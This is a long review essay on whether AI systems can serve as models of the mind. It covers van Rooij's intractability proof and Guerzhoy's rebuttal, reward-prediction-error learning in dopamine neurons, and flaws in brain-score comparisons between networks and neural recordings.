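They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them, with no errors or bias in the data. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The proof grants that thinking is computation, so some program for human behaviour must exist. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies:

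Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of guessing one of these at random. The margin *ε* can be tiny, and it can shrink as *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, goes up, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 1.1% of the time could be good enough. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible.

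Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this is intractable, meaning that every method needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For a situation of 100 bits, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than a million trillion trillion.

The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable, given the standard assumption that problems called NP-hard have no fast solution.

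If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours. She could then test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it kept failing to, the second would be. Her method would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so she can't have such a method.

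### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof begins with examples from human behaviour, but that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source. The proof's appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution", and the only restriction is that a computer must be able to generate the examples quickly. They could come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can in practice work out the rule from examples. A method could learn human behaviour perfectly well and still fail on these.

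Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to a different task. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leaves every step of the proof unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to label those photographs, though convolutional networks were doing this well by 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter than average grey. The argument does establish that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do, a result computer scientists have known in roughly this form since the 1980s.

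One possible repair is to say that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for most algorithms. The problem may become easy if the data include what they write down, because the learner then has the intermediate steps. Without those notes, the problem may be hard for a reason that tells us little about the mind, as when no machine could learn to predict the messages that somebody encodes with a secret key.

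The idealised problem that van Rooij and colleagues pose is easier than the real one in some ways, since real data have errors, but harder in another, because Dr. Ingenia has to cope with examples that no human would produce. This weakens another argument they could make, that the real problem must be at least as hard as theirs because theirs is easier.

I think Guerzhoy is right about the proof... 

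...but only about the proof. Guerzhoy acknowledges not having shown that human behaviour is learnable. Some logic puzzles of a generally hard type are easy because each condition mentions only two things. Nobody has shown whether learning human behaviour is also an easy case of a generally hard problem.

### What the machines of 2026 show about the theorem

The theorem is about the worst case, so no machine's success could refute it. According to the theorem, every fast learning method fails on some source of examples, but a method that fails on scrambled codes can still do well on conversation. The theorem also describes what happens as situations grow without limit, whereas every real test uses situations of limited size.

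The success of AI systems does count against the forecast that van Rooij and colleagues drew from the theorem. They wrote that performance "cannot scale up" and that AI systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately", although the theorem only requires a system to do slightly better than chance. Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of unfamiliar passages far better than chance. They have since progressed from writing essays to helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, in the computer-checked proof of November 2026. None of this would have worked if human writing had as little learnable structure as the output of a hash function.

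But a machine's ability does not show that it thinks as people do. No person had managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the machine's proof is hardly evidence that it works like a human mind. A model of the mind also has to reproduce people's mistakes and limits. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will keep finding differences between machines and people. That prediction may well be right even if their own proof fails.

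Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They argue that human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores because, they say, the questions leak into the training data, the tests are badly made and companies optimise for them. These are good reasons to distrust an exam score, but they don't explain how an AI system could produce a proof that nobody had written before. Their argument would also exclude too much for van Rooij's purposes, because it applies to models made "with or without computers" and so seems to threaten any computational theory of the mind.

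### Artefacts and theories

A critic can give up the theorem and still hold that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to explain a mind. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, Van Rooij and Guest (2026) accuse the field of AI of "conflating artifacts for theories of cognition, or even minds themselves". They compare a machine that predicts behaviour with a tide table. Sailors could look up the time of high water long before anyone could explain it by the moon's gravity, and even a perfect table would not show that the moon was involved.

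Van Rooij and colleagues call the opposing view "makeism". A makeist believes that building a mind would be enough to explain it, and perhaps that it can't be explained any other way. Hassabis comes close to this view when he ranks building an intelligent artefact above experiments on brains, though he also wants to compare the artefact with the brain.

An artefact can embody a theory if someone can say what its parts stand for. In Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which Craik used as his example of a model, the pulleys stood for regular components of the tide, many of which follow the motions of the sun and moon. A trained network doesn't come with such an account. Supporters of goal-driven modelling can answer that their theory is the recipe for the network, and the network only shows what follows from it. The theory might claim that a system with a certain layout, trained on a certain task,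 will come to respond like the visual cortex. That claim is brief and specific enough to be proved wrong. This answer works less well for commercial language models, because companies often keep the recipe secret.

Van Rooij and Guest also distinguish tasks from capacities. Choosing between two products on a screen is a task, while decision-making is a capacity that people use in all kinds of situations. A program that fits people's choices in the task doesn't yet explain the capacity. Lampinen makes nearly the same complaint about narrow models, but he proposes training larger networks on more tasks. Van Rooij and Guest think this would only produce a more convincing decoy.

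Some critics of treating AI systems as models of minds want AI to give psychologists concepts, formal tools and proofs. A theorist would begin by stating a mental capacity as a precise problem, with inputs and outputs, then ask whether anything could solve it in a realistic time. Suppose a theory holds that people always settle on the most consistent set of beliefs. With 30 beliefs that someone can accept or reject, there are about a billion sets to consider, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion. If a proof shows that no method can solve every case in a realistic time, people can't always be doing this. The theorist might then find that the problem becomes easy when the links between beliefs never form a loop. That would suggest a more specific theory, which psychologists could test by checking whether people do worse when their beliefs form loops.

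Simulations serve in this programme as thought experiments run on a computer. They can show that a mechanism could produce an effect, but not that people's minds use it. This work takes time, and van Rooij told Radboud University that "we can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code".

The proposal is good, and the argument over the Ingenia proof is an example of it in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues stated their claim precisely enough for Guerzhoy to find the step that fails. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a 2026 paper that sorts sceptical arguments by the computational limit they invoke, also uses the proof to show how formal statements expose mistakes. But the proposal doesn't require psychologists to give up the other uses of AI. Van Rooij and Guest say that cognitive science can't be automated, partly on the basis of the same disputed theorem. But AutoCog has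 already produced a theory that made successful predictions about new volunteers, though for a task and not a whole capacity.

### "Only" predicting the next word

A popular objection is that a language model can't be a model of thought because it only predicts words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the Redescription Fallacy. Describing a piano as hammers striking strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as a collection of firing cells doesn't show that it can't think. Ruling out an ability requires evidence that a system of that kind couldn't have it, not just a low-level description of the system.

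Multiple realisability, which the sceptics rely on elsewhere, supports this reply. "Predicts the next word" describes what a system does, but not how. To continue "4,817 plus 2,659 is", one system could look up the answer in its training data, while another could add the numbers. Both predict the next word, but only the second does arithmetic. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that engineers build and train the models to predict text, but argues that calling them "just" next token predictors underrates them.

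The worry behind the objection is still serious. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes for a person by looking up replies that a large team has written in advance. Most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, however well it talked. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the default explanation of a language model's success and asking what evidence would refute it.

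Some of that evidence comes from small artificial languages, where researchers control everything the network has seen. In one, called SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and researchers test it on combinations left out of its training. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Later transformers, sometimes with changes to their design or training, have reached good or even perfect scores that a table of stored answers could not reach.

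In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought combines separate symbols according to rules, so a neural network must either fail to explain this or be just another way of running the rules. The transformers succeeded on these tests, but they might have learned something equivalent to rules and symbols, or they might combine patterns of activity without separate symbols. Millière and Buckner say that researchers can't tell which is true from behaviour alone, so they have to examine the steps inside the network.

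## Reward learning and dopamine, a theory that passed from machines to brains

Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions, also describes when certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire. Dopamine is a chemical that helps animals learn from rewards. Many of the sceptics' objections to trained networks don't apply here, because neuroscience took an equation from machine learning, and people can read an equation. Temporal-difference learning is therefore the best evidence for the proposal to study the brain by building intelligence from a theory.

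### Learning from changes in prediction

A rat learns that a light comes before food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the food follows as before, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that animals learn only when a prediction is wrong. This explains the result, because the light already predicts the food and the rat has no error to learn from.

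Their rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the timing within it. But rewards often come long after whatever led to them. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not find out until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and by then it has made several other turns that could have been the mistake.

Sutton and Barto's method doesn't wait for the final result. The learner divides its experience into states, which are the situations it can be in, and estimates the total reward still to come from each one. If the estimates are right, the value of one state equals the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. Any mismatch is an error:

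*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the state the learner has just left and *s*′ is the one it has entered. *V* is the learner's estimate of a state's value, *r* is any reward it received on the way, and *γ* discounts later rewards, as in the formula for reward maximisation. *V*(*s*) is what the learner expected, and *r* + *γV*(*s*′) is what it has received plus what it expects now. The difference, *δ*, is a *reward prediction error*. The learner corrects *V*(*s*) by adding a fraction of *δ*, set by the learning rate.

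Suppose a light comes on without warning, a pause follows, and then a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. All the values start at 0, the learning rate is a half and, for simplicity, *γ* is 1. Since nothing predicts the light, assume that the value of the time before it stays at 0. The errors are then:

| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
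| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected, and the error raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second, the monkey moves from a light worth 0 to a pause worth 0.5, which produces an error before any juice arrives. That error raises the value of the light to 0.25, so on the third trial the light produces an error too. By the tenth, almost all of the error occurs when the light appears. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that moment is about −1.

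With *γ* at 0.9, the error at the light would settle at 0.81, and each extra step of waiting would reduce it by another 10 percent.

### Recordings from monkeys

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared such recordings with the equation. Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, even though no outside cue marked the time.

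The three results match the first trial, the tenth trial and the missing juice in the example. They also rule out the simpler idea that dopamine signals pleasure, because the monkeys still got their juice after the neurons stopped responding to it. In a related experiment, the burst came back when fully predicted juice arrived half a second early or late.

Later work tested the size of the error as well as its timing. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys went through several steps, with a reward becoming more likely towards the end. Their dopamine responses closely followed the error calculated from the sum of future rewards.

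The model's one weak point was how it represented time. To learn when the juice is due, a brain must tell apart the moments between the light and the juice. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light, but acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how brains represent a stimulus over time.

### Many predictions instead of one

A learner of this kind estimates only the average reward. If one cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability, and another always leads to 5, it gives both cues a value of 5. AI researchers developed *distributional reinforcement learning* to preserve the difference between such cues. It uses many units, each of which learns at one rate when a reward is better than expected and at another when it is worse.

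A unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 7.5 for the uncertain cue, because a good surprise of 2.5 then has the same effect as a bad surprise of 7.5. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. For the certain cue, every unit settles at 5. The spread of the units' values therefore shows how uncertain the reward is, and with enough units one can work out the chance of each outcome. In some AI systems, this method at least doubles performance.

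If dopamine neurons work like this, the same reward should excite some of them and suppress others. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, including Hassabis, looked for this in recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made from mice (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). The mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers found the reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from a drop in firing to a rise. If every neuron used the average, they would all reverse at about the same amount.

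Some neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more than usual between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired reliably more than usual and 10 fired reliably less. Random variation can't explain these differences, because the reversal points estimated from half of the data predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58.

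In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water to the mice. Of 31 neurons, 10 were "optimistic", meaning their response to the 50% odour was unusually close to their response to the 90% one. Another 9 were "pessimistic". Chance alone would have made about three neurons appear optimistic or pessimistic.

More specifically, the theory predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points, and Dabney and colleagues found that they did. The researchers could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards, including several of its peaks, from these two properties alone. The same method failed on simulated neurons that all used the average reward.

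Neuroscientists had noticed such differences between dopamine neurons before but treated them as measurement error, an incidental finding or a problem for the theory. One early study mentioned them only in a footnote. As Gershman would expect, the neuroscientists needed an idea of what to look for, and in this case the idea came from AI.

### The 2025 studies

Other researchers proposed explanations of the same data that don't involve a distribution. A stronger test was to check whether the striatum, the main region that dopamine neurons send signals to, stores one. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,997 neurons there in 12 mice. Of six odours, two meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres, and two meant either 2 or 6 with equal chances. Activity in the striatum differed more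 between an odour that meant 4 microlitres and one that meant 2 or 6 than between two odours that meant the same thing. Differences in behaviour could not account for this, because the mice licked equally in anticipation of the certain and the uncertain water.

The team also killed dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, the striatum distinguished certain from uncertain rewards less well, as the theory predicts. But it distinguished rewarded odours from unrewarded ones as well as the other side did. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons survived, or that information about average reward arrived from the healthy side. They also mention a more radical possibility, that animals can learn average reward without dopamine.

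*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar variety among individual neurons outside the dopamine system in monkeys. Those neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

Dopamine neurons also vary in how much they discount the future. A learner with a single discount factor *γ* can confuse a small reward soon with a large one later. If *γ* is 0.5 per second, one drop of juice in one second and four drops in three seconds are both worth 0.5. A second unit with a *γ* of 0.9 values them at 0.9 and 2.9, so the two units together can tell the rewards apart. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in mice. An earlier version by Masset and colleagues (2023) reported that a neuron's discount in one task correlated with its discount in another,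 which suggests that the discount is a lasting property of the cell.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, describes the result as a map of possible rewards across time and size. The sample was small, and the paper's supplement shows that 29 of the 43 identified neurons came from two of the six mice.

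### Who deserves the credit

The psychologists Rescorla and Wagner had already contributed roughly the *r* − *V*(*s*) part of the equation, an error equal to the reward received minus the reward expected. Sutton and Barto added *γV*(*s*′), the value of what comes next. Without that term, the neurons' response to juice would still fade with training, but no response would appear at the light. Schultz and colleagues say that data on animal learning inspired the method, though Gershman thinks the data alone were not enough.

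Distributional learning has a clearer origin in AI, and it influenced neuroscience directly. According to Neuroscience News, Sousa traced the 2025 study to a talk on the subject by DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick. The idea of many discount rates is harder to assign to one field. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) came from a neuroscience department and describes a model built from many small learners, each with its own *γ*. Kurth-Nelson later helped to lead the study with Dabney.

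Evidence that a brain uses any of these theories had to come from recordings of neurons. When Montague and colleagues (1996) applied prediction errors to dopamine, they relied on recordings that Schultz's group had published between 1990 and 1993. Dabney's team likewise relied on recordings that other researchers had made in mice. The theories provided an interpretation of these recordings, but temporal-difference learning would have remained a useful method for machines even if the neurons had behaved differently.

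The success is also limited to one signal. An animal has to recognise a light before it can learn what the light predicts, and the equation doesn't explain that recognition or why a monkey values juice. Even dopamine neurons carry other information. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that some of their activity relates to the animal's behaviour, and that different groups of these neurons combine this activity with the learning signal in different mixtures.

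### A rival account

Some neuroscientists deny that dopamine carries this error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. If a light has come before juice more often than chance would predict, the animal infers that the light causes the juice. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Juice is such an event from the start, and the light becomes one when the animal learns that it causes the juice.

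Both theories fit the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which they expected the theories' predictions to differ. They measured dopamine release in mice, in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, about 12 seconds apart on average. According to the temporal-difference theory, the earliest drops should produce the largest response, because the mice expect them least. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn to like the sugar water.

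Another test lengthened the wait between a sound and the sugar water from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon learned to lick later. If later rewards count for less, the dopamine response to the sound should have fallen, but it didn't fall significantly. Jeong and colleagues also looked for the intermediate stage in the worked example, where part of the error appears during the pause. They found only a growing response to the sound, although Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift earlier that year.

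In the last test, mice received one cue, then a second, then a reward. The researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In simulations of the temporal-difference theory, this prevented learning. Every mouse learned anyway and developed a dopamine response to the first cue.

These results count against the usual version of the theory, but its predictions depend on how the learner divides time into states, a weakness that Schultz and colleagues identified in 1997. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't exclude every possible choice of states, and say that this freedom makes the theory "currently unfalsifiable". In one of their tests, for example, the response to a cue fell when the mice also got sugar water between trials. This contradicts the theory only if the time between trials doesn't count as a state, because otherwise the extra rewards would raise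 its value and reduce the error at the cue. In the worked example, raising the value of the time before the light from 0 to 0.6 would cut the error at the light from 1 to 0.4.

### Evidence from the circuit

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) defend the older theory by examining the circuit that could compute the error. In untrained mice, they used light to activate D1 neurons, one of the two main types of neuron in the striatum. If the activity of these neurons represents *V*, dopamine should rise when the stimulation begins and dip when it ends, and it did both.

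During steady stimulation, dopamine stayed below its normal level. The equation also predicts this. If *V* stays at 1 and *γ* is 0.9, then with no reward *δ* is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. If the circuit registered only changes in *V*, dopamine would have returned to normal, and a model of such a circuit fitted the data worse. The best fit gave a *γ* of about 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 from Masset's mice but far from the value of about 0.9 in the study by Sousa and colleagues.

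Campbell and colleagues also trained mice by following an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine neurons instead of a natural reward. The mice gradually developed a dopamine response to the odour and a dip when the stimulation did not follow. Both effects were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

The circuit experiment shows that part of the brain can compute a temporal difference, but not that this computation explains all the dopamine signals Jeong and colleagues measured. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the causal theory, says the findings do not "totally rule out" that alternative, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran the circuit experiment, doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences,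 or even on dopamine.

To decide between the theories, both sides would have to fix their assumptions before seeing the results. Researchers could record how neurons in each mouse keep track of time and use those recordings to set the states in the temporal-difference model. They could then repeat the tests with random drops and with suppressed dopamine, taking measurements in both the core of the nucleus accumbens, where Jeong and colleagues worked, and its lateral part, where Campbell and colleagues did.

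If the response to random drops still grew and the mice still learned the first cue, but the model predicted neither result, the temporal-difference theory would be wrong about this signal. If the model predicted both, the causal theory would lose some of its best evidence. The results might also differ between the two places, in which case each theory could be right about part of the striatum.

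## Whether predicting brain activity shows a shared mechanism

Neuroscientists can test a theory of dopamine by using its equation to predict the result of a new experiment. Nobody has such an equation for understanding a sentence or recognising a chair, so researchers who compare networks with brains in these areas rely heavily on brain scores, which measure how well a network predicts brain activity. A network may score well because it works as the brain does, or only because it has learned the same regularities in a different way. Some well-known scores also turned out to depend more on when the recordings were made than on language.

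### How a meaningless variable can predict a brain

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on held-out sentences chosen at random. But the volunteers in their main dataset had read passages of three or four sentences, so the training data usually included neighbours of a held-out sentence. This matters because brain recordings made close together tend to be alike whatever the words are. Blood flow drifts slowly, and a volunteer may be drowsy for a whole passage.

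Suppose a voxel responds to four passages as follows, and researchers hold out the third sentence of each. Their only predictor is which passage a sentence belongs to. The regression can then do no better than predict the average of the passage's other three sentences:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 4 | Prediction for sentence 3 | Recorded for sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
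| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.81, though the predictor contains no information about the words. If the researchers hold out whole passages instead, the regression has learned nothing about the new passages, so it predicts the same value for every sentence and explains none of the variance.

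Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) slightly refined this predictor in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. Their version gives each sentence numbers that are similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. When test sentences were chosen at random, it predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL, the best model in the original study. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another. A language model can benefit from the same leak, because sentences in a passage share a topic and the model processes each one together with those before it.

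Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis on all three original datasets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the meaningless predictor's score dropped to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above that. The original study's main conclusions held up less well. Among models that take context into account, those better at predicting the next word no longer had reliably higher brain scores. That relationship had been the main evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. In the passage dataset, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers was also nearly reversed.

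Hosseini and colleagues also chose their test sentences at random, so a study with better-chosen test sentences needs to check their finding that a model can predict brain responses after training on only about as many words as a child hears.

### Sentence length and untrained networks

Simple explanations remain even with a better split. Hadidi and colleagues built another predictor that used only the position of the words or sentences and the rate at which words arrive. It did about as well as GPT-2 XL on two of the three datasets. For the third, the passages, they added GloVe, which gives each word the same set of numbers in every context. The combined predictor accounted for more than 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained, and adding GPT-2 XL to it reliably improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels.

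The same predictor explains why GPT-2 XL scored so well before any training. Feghhi and colleagues traced this partly to how its units transform their inputs, which leaves the average output slightly above zero. They represented each sentence by the sum of its words' outputs, so these small amounts accumulate. If each word contributes 0.1 on average, a sentence of 6 words totals 0.6 and one of 12 words totals 1.2. The untrained network's output therefore reflects sentence length, and it also reflects the position of each word. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity the network could predict, so its score is no evidence that transformers have a brain-like design.

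But in the electrode recordings, activity rises as people read through a sentence and build up its meaning. A simple count of the words so far may predict this activity because it tracks real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell from these data whether the count reflects that processing or is just a confound.

### How far the leak spreads

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the technical criticism but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Many laboratories already held out continuous stretches of recording. Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found only one that had chosen its test data at random. Nastase also thought that the original datasets were unusual. They came from 20 people in all, most of whom read short passages or isolated sentences. In other research, with about 100 people in scanners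 or with hours of stories, better word prediction did go with better brain prediction. (Nastase even found a leak in the critics' own preprint, which had standardised the predictors using the test data as well as the training data.)

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that the correlations remain when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or measure similarity differently, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. The objection also doesn't apply to Tuckute and colleagues' experiment, in which sentences chosen with GPT-2 XL increased or reduced activity in the language networks of new participants. Slow drift in the first group's recordings couldn't explain that result, and neither could sentence length, since every sentence had six words.

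Much of what language models predict about the brain's response to language concerns individual words. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed the brain responses of three people who listened to about twenty hours of stories. They attributed about 60% of the explained variance to words and their senses, and 30% to syntax and to roles such as who performed an action. The 30% is much more than researchers could detect in older datasets, but a model could still explain most of this variance using only word meanings.

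### Networks that improve at the task and fit the brain less well

Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks which recognised objects better also predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend has stopped, so engineers no longer improve models of the brain just by building better products. On the standard test from Brain-Score, networks got better at predicting responses in the inferior temporal cortex until they labelled about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet correctly. At that point they explained about half of the variance in the responses. Among the best-fitting networks, further gains in accuracy went with worse predictions.

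Linsley and colleagues then tested several hundred networks from a public library on a second set of recordings. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and 4 did better. One of the 4, EVA-02, was released in 2023 but fitted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Below the turning point, more accurate networks and those with more training data tended to fit better. Above it, none of the design or training features the researchers examined explained how well a network fitted.

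The researchers suspect the networks now use features that people ignore. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the parts of a picture that helped identify the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The closest network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps less because they also used features such as background textures and watermarks.

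This is a problem for the claim that hard tasks have few solutions, since several hundred networks got better at the task without getting closer to the brain. Cao and Yamins could reply that labelling internet photographs isn't what the visual cortex evolved to do. That reply is reasonable, but it means researchers have to know the brain's real task before they can use the argument, and they can't learn that from accuracy on a popular benchmark. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), which reported the decline earlier, says that larger and more accurate networks still capture many aspects of primate behaviour better.

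Linsley and colleagues partly undid the damage by training networks to label photographs while also relying on the pixels that people had highlighted by clicking. These networks predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons significantly better, even though the extra training used only these clicks.

Larger language models have not got worse in this way, but their fit to brain activity seems to have stopped improving. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared models from three families using recordings from nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights fitted the recordings reliably worse than those with 3 billion, but increasing the size from 3 billion to 14 billion improved the fit little or not at all. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found no consistent gain between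 about 7 and 14 billion, using recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. These results are compatible with earlier studies that found an advantage for size, because those studies included much smaller models. They provide little evidence about today's largest models, which have far more than 14 billion weights.

Model size may not explain why language models fail to predict some brain activity. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for parts of stories where GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses poorly. Two themes stood out, social-emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on material about these themes improved the model's predictions.

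### Controlled experiments on vision

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues published *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They object that most brain scores for vision are based on large collections of photographs, in which many features occur together. Photographs of cats, for example, show both their outlines and their fur, so a network that relies only on fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to outlines.

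An experimenter can separate shape from texture by drawing a cat with an elephant's skin. People identify it as a cat, whereas a standard network trained on ImageNet tends to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many experiments in which psychologists change one feature at a time, and concluded that the networks account for almost none of the results. They want modellers to explain these experiments instead of competing over predictions.

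Tal Golan and colleagues replied, much as Doerig and colleagues argue, that a failure counts against one network, not the whole approach. Results on images like the elephant-skinned cat partly support them, since some later networks, trained on far more images, choose the shape most of the time. James DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others complained that Bowers's group had no alternative model that could take any image and predict how a person would respond. They proposed adding more human experiments to Brain-Score so that every model would be tested on them.

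DiCarlo's group is right that a list of failures isn't a model of vision, but the lack of a rival model doesn't show that the leading network has the right mechanism. Adding experiments to a benchmark helps only if the benchmark still shows individual failures, because a network could fail every test of shape and still rank highly on its average over a hundred datasets.

Bowers and others have since extended the argument from vision to reasoning. Another team had found that people take longer over problems for which a reasoning model writes more text before answering, and took this as strong alignment between people and the model. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the correlation doesn't establish the causal link this conclusion assumes. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes longer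 than multiplying two single digits by almost any method, so difficulty alone could make both response time and text length increase.

### Who did what to whom

Researchers can use language to separate features that usually occur together. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words but describe different events. A model that represents only which words appear can't tell the two sentences apart.

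For *When word order matters* (2025), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added a detail or replaced a word, and others swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all the sentences in a powerful brain scanner.

The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of sentences and how similar a model's internal numbers were for the same pair. They then calculated the correlation between the two lists of similarities, rather than fitting an encoding model. If the brain's responses to the two cameraman sentences are very different but a model's numbers for them are nearly identical, that pair lowers the correlation.

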